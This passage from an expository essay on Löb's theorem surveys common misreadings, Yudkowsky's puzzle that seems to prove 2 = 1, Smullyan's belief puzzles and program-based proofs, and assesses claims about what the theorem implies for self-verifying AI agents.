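| If PA proves φ, then φ is true | □φ → φ | For every φ, if PA is sound |
| PA proves that if φ is provable, then φ | PA ⊢ □φ → φ | Only if PA proves φ |
| If PA proves that φ is provable, then PA proves φ | If PA ⊢ □φ, then PA ⊢ φ | For every φ, if PA is sound |

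The entry *Löb's Theorem* on the mathematics site PlanetMath conflates the last two claims, presenting them as versions of a single mistaken intuition. Both claims fail for some formal systems, but not for the same ones. The rule in the last row holds for PA if PA is sound, but it fails for PA with the false axiom □(0 = 1) added.

A reader who had found the theorem "circular and baffling" explained in a forum post, *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*, how it had come to make sense. The first version of the post had "consistency" in place of "soundness". When a commenter, Oscar Cunningham, pointed out the difference, the reader tried to show that a consistent system must be sound:

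1. Suppose PA is not sound, so that it proves some false sentence p.
2. Since p is false, ¬p is true.
3. So PA proves ¬p.
4. So PA proves both p and ¬p, and is inconsistent.

The mistake is in line 3, where the reader relied on D1, the rule that if PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. D1 requires a proof of ¬p in PA, but line 2 gives us only that ¬p is true. A sentence can be true without being provable in PA, as Goodstein's theorem is.

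Symbols don't always prevent this confusion. In the comments on *Löb's Lemma*, a post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, one reader had looked up the difference between ⊢ and □ in two other places and still couldn't see it. Critch added a longer explanation, which helped. Another reader took D3, PA ⊢ □A → □□A, to mean "if PA ⊢ □A, then □□A", and wondered for some time why it wasn't a special case of D1. In D3, PA proves the whole conditional, □A → □□A.

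### A hypothesis that seems to need no proof

Most people believe that whatever PA proves is true. So when they read "suppose PA proves □φ → φ", they tend to think about whether the conditional is true and don't notice that the theorem requires PA to prove it.

Many such misreadings appear in the comments on *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem*, Yudkowsky's illustrated version of the proof, published in 2008 with Herreshoff's help. One commenter accepted □C → C as "what we'd all like to believe" and couldn't see how anything followed from it. The commenter also doubted that a formal system could distinguish provability from truth, since it only derives theorems from axioms.

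□φ and φ are different sentences whether or not PA has a concept of truth. If φ is Goodstein's theorem, for example, then φ is about certain sequences of numbers, while □φ is about whether some number codes a proof of φ in PA. A PA proof of □φ → φ would have to derive the claim about sequences from the claim that such a number exists. It can't use the premise that all of PA's theorems are true, because PA has no formula for "is true".

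Conditionals with a false first half also confuse readers. In the same comments, J Thomas asked how anyone could prove that if PA proved 6 to be prime, then 6 would be prime. PA doesn't prove that 6 is prime, and J Thomas argued that a system that did would no longer be PA, so nobody could sensibly say what would follow. Larry D'Anna replied that in logic "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B", which is true whenever A is false. Set theory can prove the conditional about 6 and the corresponding one for every other sentence of arithmetic.

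J Thomas's argument resembles Löb's theorem but doesn't specify which system contains the proof. J Thomas reasoned that if nobody can prove "if PA proves A, then A" when A is false, then anyone who has a proof of that conditional can conclude that A is true, and therefore saw little mystery in the theorem. But without a specified system, the argument would also apply to proofs in set theory, where it fails because set theory proves the conditional for "6 is prime", which is false.

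Students make similar mistakes with much simpler material. For *Logical implications as mathematical objects* (2025), Norton, Antonides and colleagues interviewed seven students taking a first university course on proofs. They recorded fourteen kinds of persistent difficulty, ten of which they knew from earlier research. The four new ones included overlooking the case in which the first half of a conditional is false, and confusing the truth of "if p, then q" with the truth of p.

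They also distinguish two ways students treat a conditional, "if p, then q". Some treat it as an instruction to check whether p is true and, if so, to conclude q. Others treat it as a single statement that they can negate, rephrase or combine with other statements. The two groups had markedly different difficulties. The study is small and isn't about Löb's theorem, but the distinction seems relevant. Someone who reads □φ → φ as an instruction will start by checking whether φ has a proof, whereas the theorem's premise is that the conditional itself has a proof.

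### Where does φ come from?

The conditional □φ → φ is weaker than φ, because it follows from φ. Ordinarily, a conditional is no reason to believe its second half. For example, "If the receipt shows that Ann paid, then Ann paid" is no evidence that she paid. So a theorem that goes from □φ → φ to φ seems to reach a conclusion that its premise doesn't support.

The derivation of Löb's theorem begins with a *proof* of □φ → φ in PA. It uses that proof to prove the Löb sentence L, and from there proves φ.

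In the discussion of the post about soundness, one commenter compared the theorem to the familiar method of complete induction. To prove that every number has some property, it is enough to prove that each number n has it *if all smaller numbers do*. This also looks weaker than the conclusion. Similarly, someone who wants to prove φ in PA may assume □φ. The reader who wrote the post said that the comparison didn't help. With induction, it is easy to see how the property spreads from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and so on, but there is no similar way to picture Löb's theorem.

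That reader preferred the contrapositive, that PA can prove □φ → φ only in the trivial cases where it already proves φ. This version makes the theorem much less strange, and it works well for 2 + 2 = 4 and Goodstein's theorem. It works less well for Henkin's sentence H, because there the proof of □H → H comes first and only Löb's theorem shows that PA proves H.

### A proof that 2 = 1

After the cartoon, Yudkowsky set a puzzle that depends on misreading the theorem. It uses the deduction theorem, a standard result which says that if a system can prove F once we add H to its axioms, then the original system proves H → F. The argument goes like this:

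1. By Löb's theorem, whenever we have □C → C, we can prove C.
2. By the deduction theorem, (□C → C) → C is therefore a theorem, for every C.
3. In ordinary logic, (X → Y) → Y implies ¬X → Y. So ¬□C → C, which means that every statement without a proof is true.
4. There is no proof that 2 = 1.
5. Therefore, 2 = 1.

Some readers doubted line 3. One asked whether "smoke implies fire, therefore fire" really implies that if there is no smoke, there is fire. It does, though it sounds odd. If there is no smoke, "if there is smoke, there is fire" counts as true, and the original statement then implies that there is fire.

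Others blamed line 4, because PA can't prove that 2 = 1 has no proof. That is correct if PA is consistent, but the error comes earlier. Line 3 implies that PA proves ¬□(2 = 1) → 2 = 1. Since PA also proves that 2 = 1 is false, it would then prove □(2 = 1), which states that PA is inconsistent.

A third group noticed that something was wrong with the formula in line 2, but repaired only its second half. The table compares their version with the original and with the internal form of Löb's theorem, taking C to be 2 = 1 and assuming that PA is sound:

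| Formula | First half | Second half | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (□C → C) → C | True | False | False |
| (□C → C) → □C | True | False | False |
| □(□C → C) → □C | False | False | True |

The first half of the last formula is false because PA would prove its own consistency if it proved □(2 = 1) → 2 = 1.

One reader who knew the correct formula couldn't see what was wrong with removing the outer box from each side to get the first formula, and gave up after hours of thought. That step is invalid because □A → □B means only that if A has a proof, so does B. Let A be Goodstein's theorem and B be 0 = 1. Then □A → □B is true, because A has no proof, but A → B is false.

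Another reader kept the boxes and still nearly proved 2 = 1. Since □C → C is true in this case, the reader replaced it with the word "true". PA can prove something trivially true, so the first half of the formula seemed to hold, and □C followed. The reader then spotted the mistake. The box applies to a quoted sentence, and we can swap that sentence for another only if PA *proves* the two equivalent, even if we know from outside PA that both are true.

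### The exact flaw

The argument fails at line 2, as D'Anna explained in the comments. Written out in full, the two theorems have different hypotheses:

- **Deduction theorem:** if PA with H added as an axiom proves F, then PA ⊢ H → F.
- **Löb's theorem:** if PA ⊢ □C → C, then PA ⊢ C.

To use the deduction theorem, we would need to know that PA proves C once we *add* □C → C to its axioms. Löb's theorem applies only when PA *already* proves □C → C.

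Yudkowsky wanted the answer to identify the step that fails if we try to prove the missing statement. One reader objected that the point of having a proof is to use the result without looking inside. That is fair, since the mismatch between the hypotheses is enough to reject the argument. But the mismatch doesn't explain why Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the enlarged system, which proves □C → C in one line.

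IssaRice, in *Eliezer Yudkowsky's Löb's theorem puzzle*, answers this by repeating the proof for the enlarged system. Call that system PA*, and let □ still mean "provable in PA". With the line numbers of the thirteen-line derivation given earlier, and C in place of φ, the attempt goes as follows:

- **Lines 1 to 9** are theorems of PA, so PA* proves them too.
- **Line 10**, □L → C, follows from line 9 and the new axiom.
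- **Line 11**, L, follows from lines 1 and 10.
- **Line 12**, □L, does *not* follow. It would mean that PA proves L, but the proof of L that we have just found uses an axiom that PA lacks.

Without line 12, we can't prove C. The cartoon divides the proof into different steps, and the faulty one is step 8, which was the answer Yudkowsky wanted.

We could fix line 12 by letting □ mean "provable in PA*" throughout, but then line 10 would fail. It would need the assumption that if *PA\** proves C, then C, and the new axiom covers only proofs in PA.

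When C is 2 = 1, the new axiom amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. If PA is sound, PA* therefore never proves 2 = 1. The sentence L is then Gödel's sentence G, which is true. PA* proves G, so line 11 is correct, but line 12 is false because PA does not prove G.

Critch gives an even shorter example in the discussion of *Löb’s Lemma*. If we add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom, the new system proves that PA is consistent, but it can't prove that PA itself proves this.

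People lose track of the system in other ways too. According to Dowek, when students first hear that arithmetic is incomplete, they naturally assume that someone forgot an axiom and that adding it would settle every question. But the enlarged system, if consistent, is still incomplete.

### A sentence about itself

The proof also depends on a sentence L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Nobody has reason to assert such a sentence outside logic, so a reader can't judge whether it is plausible before following the proof. L closely resembles the Santa Claus sentence, which can be used to "prove" anything, so a careful reader may suspect a trick.

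One commenter on the cartoon rewrote the proof in a few lines of ordinary prose but skipped the construction of L, calling it "difficult, confusing, self-referential". Dowek mentions a broader misunderstanding, common among philosophical commentators, that incompleteness shows a theory can't express statements about itself. But Gödel's second theorem requires a theory to be able to express its own consistency, because otherwise we couldn't ask whether the theory proves it.

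In *Open technical problem*, a November 2022 post, Critch calls the cartoon the best attempt so far to make the theorem intuitive, but "still quite confusing", and blames the self-referential sentence. He observes that documents often refer to themselves, while single sentences rarely do. As an example, he writes that the aim of "this post" is to find a new kind of proof, then points out that readers won't have found that sentence strange, because it refers to the whole post, which contains plenty of other things. He would therefore like a proof of Löb's theorem in which the proof refers to itself and no sentence does.

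Critch's observation is a conjecture. He isn't sure why people are more comfortable with one kind of self-reference than the other, but suggests that they may tolerate something referring to itself only if it has enough other content. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving readers both kinds of proof. The comments on the cartoon don't settle it either. Hardly any of the mistaken answers involve L, but the puzzle was about the deduction theorem, so readers had little reason to mention L.

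## Can the theorem and its consequence be put in everyday words?

A lay version of Löb's theorem can leave out the proof, including the odd sentence L. It still has to convey a claim with several layers: if a system proves "if this system proves φ, then φ", then it proves φ. Each version people have tried changes at least one of these layers.

### Words of one syllable

Boolos explained Gödel's second theorem in less than a page, using only words of one syllable. He used "proved" to mean proved "with the aid of the whole of math". We can prove that two plus two is not five, and we can prove that we can prove it. But unless math is "a lot of bunk", we can't prove that there is no proof that two plus two is five.

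This matches the formal theorem well. "A lot of bunk" means inconsistent. The phrase "can be proved" sometimes stands for ⊢ and sometimes for □, but this does little harm because he has already tied it to one system.

Short words don't make the layers go away, though. Boolos ends by remarking that the theorem is itself provable. In symbols, this is

⊢ □¬□(2 + 2 = 5) → □(2 + 2 = 5)

and in his English it is a single sentence that contains the word "proved" four times. Every word in it is easy, and most readers will still have to read it twice.

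The same method works on Löb's theorem if we give the troublesome conditional a name:

For any claim C, we would like math to prove the statement "if math can prove C, then C is true." If math can prove C, it can also prove this statement, but then we don't need the statement to get C. If math can't prove C, it can't prove the statement either. Suppose C is the claim that two plus two is five. If math has no contradictions, it can't prove C, so the statement is true, but math can't prove it.

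In symbols, "math can prove the bridge" is ⊢ □C → C, and "math can prove C" is ⊢ C. The general statement holds without Boolos's condition that math is not bunk, because an inconsistent system proves both C and the bridge.

The weak point is the word "math". Boolos admits that treating the whole of mathematics as one formal theory is "no small assumption". The word also seems to cover every theory, so a reader can't tell that set theory proves every one of these bridges for PA. And the version doesn't explain why its one surprising sentence, "Then math can't prove the bridge", is true.

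### "PA cannot prove its own soundness"

The shortest summary is the title of a forum post, *Löb’s theorem simply shows that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness*. *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* opens with the similar remark that a system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent.

This is correct if "soundness" means the whole soundness schema, but it is weaker than the theorem. It implies only that PA fails to prove *some* instance of □φ → φ, so it doesn't settle whether PA proves the instance for Goodstein's theorem. A commenter on the post therefore advised remembering the theorem rather than the corollary.

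The difference matters for AI because the parent agent in the 2013 model only needs to prove that its system is sound for statements of the form "this act is safe", not for all statements. The summary leaves open that the agent might be able to prove this, but Löb's theorem rules it out unless the system proves every act safe.

People also mistake "PA cannot prove its own consistency" for "nobody can know that PA is consistent". In *Forever Undecided*, a book of logic puzzles, Smullyan (1987) recalls the mathematician André Weil's joke that God exists because arithmetic is consistent, and the Devil exists because we can't prove it. Smullyan enjoys the joke but thinks it is misleading, because we can prove that arithmetic is consistent even though PA can't.

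The theorem also has a positive summary. According to the entry *Löb's Theorem* on the mathematics wiki nLab, to prove that a proposition is provable, it is enough to prove the proposition on the assumption that it is provable. This is accurate as long as the proof and the assumption concern the same system, but it is easy to misread. A reader who assumes the proposition itself, rather than its provability, can "prove" anything, because φ → φ is always a theorem.

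### Beliefs in place of proofs

Smullyan replaces the formal system with a person who reasons about their own beliefs. "The system proves φ" becomes "the reasoner believes φ", and □φ becomes "I believe φ, or will at some time". The theorem then needs what he calls a reasoner of type 4, who meets four conditions:

1. The reasoner believes every truth of basic logic and, sooner or later, everything that follows from their beliefs by modus ponens.
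2. The reasoner knows that their beliefs are closed under modus ponens. (This is D2.)
3. Whenever the reasoner believes something, they also believe that they believe it. (This is D1.)
4. The reasoner knows that condition 3 holds. (This is D3.)

In one puzzle, such a reasoner has rheumatism and is thinking of trying the mineral baths on an island. The family doctor says that the cure is largely psychological, and that it will work if the reasoner believes it will. The reasoner trusts the doctor and takes the cure, but then starts to worry. There is no evidence that the cure will work or that the reasoner will ever believe in it.

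Every native of the island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. A native comes by and says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." This doesn't sound like much help, since the native may be a knave. But the reasoner can now argue as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that this native is a knight. Then I'll believe what the native said, that if I believe the native is a knight, the cure will work. I'll also believe that I believe it. So I'll believe that the cure will work.
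2. The doctor told me that if I believe the cure will work, it will. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is exactly what the native said. So the native is a knight.
4. Now I believe that the native is a knight, so by step 2 the cure will work.

The reasoner therefore believes in the cure, and the cure works if the doctor was right. This holds as long as the reasoner believes the island's rules, even if those rules are false.

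Here "the cure will work" is φ, and the doctor's advice is the hypothesis □φ → φ. "The native is a knight" is the Löb sentence L, because the reasoner believes it is true exactly when "if I ever believe the native is a knight, the cure will work" is true. Steps 1 and 2 correspond to the first ten lines of the formal derivation, step 3 to line 11, and step 4 to the last two lines.

The native's only role is to supply the sentence L. In PA, the diagonal lemma provides such a sentence for every φ. Smullyan gives the reasoner the same resources by inventing Löb's Island, where for every claim there is a native who says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then that claim is true." He calls a reasoner *reflexive* if they have a suitable sentence for every claim, whether or not they have been to the island. A reflexive reasoner of type 4 who hears the doctor's advice will believe in the cure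 without meeting a native.

Smullyan also calls a reasoner *modest* if they believe "if I believe p, then p" only when they believe p. In these terms, Löb's theorem is that every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest, and this wording loses none of the mathematics.

The story's happy ending can mislead, however. Suppose the doctor had said, "If you ever believe that the moon is made of cheese, then it is." By the same argument, a reflexive reasoner of type 4 who trusted the doctor would end up believing that the moon is made of cheese. Smullyan calls a reasoner *conceited* if they accept such a conditional for every claim, and a conceited reasoner of this kind would end up believing everything. This second case is much closer to the theorem's role in AI, where self-trust is the dangerous assumption.

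### Prophecies and promises

In *Open technical problem*, Critch puts the theorem in terms of prophecies. If an agent believes that believing a certain prophecy would make it come true, the agent will believe the prophecy. This is the theorem's internal form, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The wording is memorable, but "make it come true" adds a causal claim that isn't in the formula. A proof in PA that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, doesn't cause 2 + 2 to equal 4. Critch limits his version to agents who reason validly, but that isn't enough. The reasoner also needs a Löb sentence and the right kind of knowledge about their own beliefs.

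For some computer programs the prophecy reading is literally correct, because a proof that they will cooperate causes them to cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code before they choose whether to cooperate. One of them, DupocBot(k), looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with k limiting the proof's length. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. When it plays against a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It can be proved from the code that if there is a short enough proof of cooperation, both programs will cooperate. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists once k is large enough, so both programs find it and cooperate.

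A reader trying to understand the theorem intuitively came up with a version about promises and called the idea "meta-trust". Roughly, suppose I am a logically coherent being, and I promise you that if I promise that you can trust me, then you can. In that case, you can trust me. The reader found this obvious but couldn't explain why.

If "I promise" stands for "PA proves" and "you can trust me" stands for φ, the first half matches the hypothesis, PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The second half doesn't match the theorem's conclusion, which is that PA *proves* φ, or "I promise that you can trust me". To get from the promise to the fact, we need to know that the speaker keeps promises, or in PA's case that PA is sound. The reader did assume that the speaker never lies, but that already includes most of the trust the argument is supposed to establish.

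Promises also differ from proofs in that anyone, even a swindler, can promise that their promises are good, whereas PA can prove □φ → φ only when it can prove φ. The theorem therefore describes how rarely a system can give this kind of assurance. Smullyan remarks that trusting a system because it proves its own consistency would be as foolish as trusting a person because they claim to be always truthful.

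### The patient who doesn't believe

An obvious objection to belief stories is that a real patient may think, "If I come to believe that I'll recover, I'll recover," and never come to believe it. The patient may become confident and get well, or stay doubtful and stay ill. Both outcomes are consistent with the thought, which gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

This is right for a real patient. Henkin's question looked the same way in 1952, and Smullyan's version of it shows what the patient lacks. On Löb's Island, a native says to a reasoner of type 4, "You will believe that I am a knight." The native has told the truth if the reasoner comes to believe he is a knight and has lied otherwise, so both outcomes again seem possible. But a second native says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the first native is a knight." The argument about the cure now applies, and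 the reasoner comes to believe that the first native is a knight.

Nobody has given the patient a sentence like the second native's. A patient who knew some logic could make one up, such as "If I ever believe this sentence, I'll recover," but would then have to follow the argument to the end, and people don't draw every consequence of their beliefs. People are also often wrong about what they believe, so conditions 3 and 4 fail too.

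Even a patient who follows every step can reject the conclusion. A patient who notices that the argument would work just as well for the claim that the moon is made of cheese may decide to stop trusting the doctor. In one of Smullyan's puzzles, a theology student can likewise refuse to believe the professor. In contrast, □φ → φ remains a theorem of PA once it is proved, and a reasoner of type 4 can't give up a belief. The patient may also be only 80% sure of the doctor's advice, and the derivation doesn't work for degrees of belief.

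Smullyan's reasoners are strange in another way. A consistent reflexive reasoner of type 4 can't believe of any claim that they will never believe it, just as PA, if it is consistent, can't prove of any sentence that it is unprovable in PA. Ordinary people are sure they will never believe that two plus two is five, and this doesn't make them inconsistent.

Critch accepts that the theorem doesn't hold for people. In *Löb's Theorem for implicit reasoning in natural language*, he imagines a host who sends you the message "If you're implicitly invited to the party, then you're invited," where "implicitly" means that the invitation follows from things you know. A Löb-style argument then leads to the conclusion that you are invited, but Critch warns that real people may accept every premise and remain unconvinced.

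This version avoids the psychology of belief and is probably the best of the stories. But it works only if "things you know" includes the message itself, which is easy to miss. If the phrase covers only what you knew *before* the message came, the message is a new axiom about an older system, and the argument fails for the same reason the proof that 2 = 1 does.

Critch thinks people sometimes reason in roughly this way. In *Löbian emotional processing of emergent cooperation*, he describes being in a group where everyone expects the others to cooperate and cooperates for that reason. He estimates that about 40% of his own instinctive cooperation in groups has this form, and that in about 10% of cases his feelings also follow the steps of the proof. These figures come from introspection, and he cites no psychological studies. At most, they would show that people can think like this, whereas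 the theorem is about what a system must prove.

### "An AI cannot trust itself"

Popular statements of what the theorem implies for AI usually fail because they leave out conditions. In an article on mathematical limits to AI, the cybersecurity company Pentera summarizes Löb's theorem by writing that a formal system "cannot non-trivially trust itself". This is defensible because it includes the word "non-trivially", provided "trust" is meant in a technical sense, but the shorter claim "an AI cannot trust itself" is wrong in several ways.

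The theorem is about formal systems, and most AI isn't one. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* points out that a language model is not a theory with axioms, and that it isn't clear what its "consistency" would mean.

"Trust" is misleading even for an agent that does use a formal system. Such an agent relies on its own proofs every time it acts, and it can do so without proving that all its proofs of safety are right. It doesn't distrust itself either. Smullyan shows in *Forever Undecided* that if a consistent reflexive reasoner of type 4 actually holds every belief they believe they hold, they can never believe either that they are consistent or that they are inconsistent.

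The word "itself" is also wrong, because the agent has the same difficulty with a machine someone else built that uses the same axioms, and it may have no difficulty with a future version of itself that uses weaker ones.

More technical accounts also overstate the obstacle. In the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) concludes that an agent using standard logic can't trust a successor's future proofs without "essentially reproving everything from scratch". But checking a proof the successor provides is far easier than finding it again. The agent is stuck only when it has to approve the successor's actions before the proofs exist.

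A self-improving AI can verify some improvements by internal proof, such as a faster sorting method, but one kind of improvement requires a stronger theory. In the companion note on formal limits, Grigoryan is careful about language models but claims that a self-improving AI needs a stronger theory to verify its improvements in general.

Similarly, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* describes the obstacle as forbidding "full certification of a structural successor", but the obstacle rules out only one general argument for certifying successors that act on proofs in the parent's own system. A parent can still fully certify a successor that uses a suitably weaker system, or one whose code checks each answer by direct calculation.

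The June 2026 blog post *When AI Builds Itself* states that a system "cannot certify its own soundness". It should say "a consistent system", since an inconsistent one can certify anything. Unlike most popular accounts, the post also tells readers that the work concerns first-order logic and not neural networks, and that people disagree about its relevance to real systems.

Pentera also concludes that "self-attestation is not validation". This is good advice, but it hardly depends on Gödel or Löb, since an unsound system might also offer a proof of its own soundness.

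Accurate wordings tend to be longer and duller. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states that a theory can't establish "unrestricted" reflection principles "wholesale" within itself unless it already proves the statements they cover. Each of those qualifications is needed. Fallenstein and Soares describe the problem in a friendlier way. They give their agents an axiom saying that future versions of themselves that use the same proof system can be trusted, and report that the axiom seems reasonable but is too powerful. The phrase "cannot trust itself" hides the fact that an agent can adopt this axiom, but can then prove anything, including that a disastrous act is safe.

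### Two versions that survive checking

Here is a short version of the theorem that needs no training in logic:

Löb's theorem applies to any fixed system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic and lets a computer check every proof. For any claim the system can express, if the system proves "if this system has a proof of the claim, then the claim holds", it also proves the claim itself. So it can prove this statement only about claims that it can prove anyway.

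| Clause | Formal statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed system that includes ordinary arithmetic and lets a computer check every proof | T is a formal system that contains PA | This is enough for the diagonal lemma and for D1, D2 and D3. |
| The system proves "if this system has a proof of the claim, then the claim holds" | T ⊢ □φ → φ | "This system" ties □ to T. "The claim holds" stands for φ itself, so T needs no formula for truth. |
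| It also proves the claim itself | T ⊢ φ | The word is "proves", not "is true". "Also" is better than "already", because for Henkin's sentence the proof of the conditional comes first. |
| Only about claims that it can prove anyway | If T does not prove φ, then T does not prove □φ → φ | This is the contrapositive. It holds whether or not T is consistent. |

The consequence for AI takes a little more space:

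> Suppose a program acts only after proving, from fixed axioms, that the act is safe. It is considering a replacement that uses the same axioms and the same rule. The natural way to approve the replacement without predicting its actions is to prove that whatever the axioms prove safe really is safe. The program can't prove this unless its axioms prove that *every* act is safe. It can still check the replacement's proofs one at a time, or approve a replacement with suitably weaker axioms.

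| Clause | Formal statement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Performs an act only after proving that it is safe | The agent does b only if T ⊢ safe(b) | This excludes programs that act on tests or probabilities, and so today's language models. |
| The same axioms and the same rule | The successor does b only if T ⊢ safe(b) | Both agents use T, so □ has the same meaning for both. |
| Without predicting what it will do | The Vingean principle | A parent that could predict every act could check each one directly. |
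| Whatever the axioms prove safe really is safe | For every b, □safe(b) → safe(b) | This is a general statement about proofs that the parent hasn't seen. |
| Can't prove this unless its axioms prove that every act is safe | If T proves that statement, then T ⊢ "every act is safe" | This follows from Löb's theorem. If T also proves that some act is unsafe, then T is inconsistent. |
| Can still check proofs one at a time, or approve suitably weaker axioms | A checked proof gives T ⊢ safe(b), and T+1 proves the soundness of T | "Suitably" is needed, because the parent must be able to prove the weaker system sound. |

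The second version includes the word "natural" because Löb's theorem blocks the natural argument but not some others, such as Fallenstein's proof that a successor is safe for κ steps.

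## Can the proof be made intuitive?

The standard proof of Löb's theorem has two awkward parts. One is the sentence L, which refers to itself. The other is D3, the fact that PA can prove, for every φ, that if φ is provable, then "φ is provable" is provable too. People have tried to make the proof easier with pictures, computer programs and shorter derivations. Most of these attempts still use the awkward parts but make them less visible.

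### Drawing the proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff drew *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* because they wanted to see "at a glance" that the theorem is true. They draw PA as a smiling face and the sentence L as a closed box containing "if PA proves L, then C", where C is the statement to be proved.

The proof takes ten steps. The first opens the box, stating that PA proves L exactly when it proves the contents of the box. The second is the hypothesis, □C → C, and the other eight lead to C, much as in the standard derivation. The face at the start of every step is a reminder that the whole argument takes place inside PA, but many readers still lost track of this in the puzzle about 2 = 1.

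*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* describes the construction of L only in words. L has to contain a "self-replicating recipe", and the guide gives an English version of it, a 46-word sentence that quotes the same 16-word clause twice. The sentence is accurate and works like the Python program that prints itself, but hardly anyone could understand it at a glance. The guide presents the derivability conditions as "ingredients" without proving them.

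The ten steps seem correct. Gross based a computer-checked version of the theorem on them in the code repository *lob*, taking the basic principles as axioms. The drawings make the easier half of the proof more pleasant to read, but they don't make either of the awkward parts easier.

### Programs that look for proofs about themselves

Self-reference is less strange in a program, because a program can read its own code. Let M be a program that goes through all possible proofs in PA, shortest first, and halts if it finds a proof that M halts.

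The program M searches for a proof in PA that M halts, and halts if it finds one. Halting and searching forever both fit the code, so it isn't obvious which M will do. But PA proves from the code that if "M halts" has a proof in PA, then M halts. This has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that M halts, and M finds a proof and halts. "M halts" is a version of Henkin's sentence.

Now let Z be a program that searches for a proof in PA that Z *never* halts, and halts if it finds one. If Z found such a proof, it would halt, and PA could prove that it halts by retracing its steps. PA would then prove both that Z halts and that it doesn't. So if PA is consistent, Z runs forever.

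Our argument that Z never halts is not a proof in PA, so Z won't find it and halt. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove if it is true. "Z never halts" is a version of Gödel's sentence G.

The argument about M used Löb's theorem. *Explaining Löb's theorem using Turing machines* shows without the theorem that M halts, using another program instead. The same idea works for any sentence φ and gives a complete proof of the theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and let N be a program that searches all proofs in PA and halts if it finds a proof of "if N halts, then φ".

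1. Suppose N halts. Then PA proves "if N halts, then φ", because N halts only when it finds a proof of this.
2. PA also proves that N halts, by retracing N's run.
3. So PA proves φ, and by the hypothesis □φ → φ, φ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if N halts, then φ. PA can carry out this reasoning, so "if N halts, then φ" has a proof in PA.
5. N finds that proof and halts.
6. By retracing the run, PA proves that N halts. Together with step 4, this means that PA proves φ.

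Here the sentence "N halts" takes the place of L. This is probably the best version for someone who can program, because each step describes something a program does. But it still needs D3. At step 4, PA has to prove that *if* N halts, then PA proves that N halts, before anyone knows whether N halts. Retracing a run that has happened is easy, but proving in PA that any such run could be retraced takes the same long work as proving D3.

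A clear proof also doesn't guarantee a clear understanding of the theorem. After the argument about M, the same page sums up Löb's theorem as roughly the claim that provable statements are true, which is soundness, not Löb's theorem.

### Borrowing Gödel's second theorem

Sevilla Molina (2016), in *Löb's theorem and computer programs*, considers a program that searches for a proof of "if X has a proof, then X is true". If PA proves X, the program finds a proof. If PA refutes X, the program never finds one (assuming that PA is consistent), because if it did, PA could prove that X has no proof. Sevilla Molina covers the difficult case, where PA neither proves nor refutes X, in one sentence that compares it to the case where PA refutes X.

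Adding "not X" as an axiom makes the comparison exact and gives the proof of Löb's theorem that Boolos credited to Kripke. Suppose a system T proves □φ → φ, and let T′ be T with ¬φ added.

1. T′ proves ¬φ, so by the hypothesis it also proves ¬□φ, which means that T does not prove φ.
2. T proves φ exactly when T′ is inconsistent, and T′ can prove this equivalence. So T′ proves its own consistency.
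3. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
4. Therefore T proves φ.

For example, let φ be Goodstein's theorem. PA doesn't prove it, so PA with the added axiom "Goodstein's theorem is false" is consistent. If PA proved "if Goodstein's theorem has a proof in PA, then it is true", this larger system would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

The four lines contain no self-referential sentence, and they show where φ comes from, since φ is what makes T′ inconsistent. Readers who already accept Gödel's second theorem need nothing more. For everyone else, the remaining difficulty is proving Gödel's theorem, and the usual proof needs the sentence G and all three derivability conditions.

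The program Z gives a way to prove that theorem too. Let Z search for proofs in T′ instead of PA:

1. If T′ is consistent, Z never halts, for the reason given above.
2. Suppose T′ proves its own consistency. Then it can go through the same reasoning and prove that Z never halts.
3. Z finds this proof and halts.
4. By retracing the run, T′ also proves that Z halts, so T′ is inconsistent.

This is closely related to Alan Turing's result that no program can solve the halting problem of deciding, for every program, whether it halts. Turing's result implies that if T′ is consistent, some program runs forever without T′ proving that it does. If T′ could prove this for every program that runs forever, we could decide whether any program halts by searching for a proof that it halts or a proof that it doesn't until we found one. Z is a specific example of a program that runs forever without T′ proving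 it.

### The "true villain"

Step 2 of the argument about Z again requires T′ to prove that if Z halts, then T′ proves that Z halts. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (Oberhoff, 2024) rebuilds the whole subject around programs and runs into the same obstacle.

Much of the usual machinery becomes simpler this way. Gödel's prime numbers are unnecessary, because we can read any string of symbols as a number in a base as large as the alphabet, just as programmers read "FF" as a number in base 16. The diagonal lemma comes from running a program on its own code. But D3 is still difficult, and Oberhoff calls it "the true villain of the story". The usual proof has a case for every way of building a formula, and each case involves the internal details of the provability predicate.

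Oberhoff makes D3 easy to prove by changing the definition of a proof. If someone asked whether you believe that you believe that 1 + 1 = 2, you would think about the sum, not simulate your own brain thinking about it. Similarly, Oberhoff lets any line A in a proof be followed by the line "A is provable". Adding that line turns any proof of A into a proof of "A is provable".

The new definition of "provable" has to mention itself, so it again uses the trick of running a program on its own code. Checking that the definition works takes Oberhoff about two pages. The result is also about a new formula, which is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary provability predicate, but Kreisel's examples showed that two such formulas can behave differently inside PA. So Oberhoff gets a complete proof of Löb's theorem for a well-chosen □, but the difficulty remains for the □ that most people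 would write down first.

### Two programs that cooperate

The most surprising use of Löb's theorem in programming concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, with these payoffs (A's payoff first):

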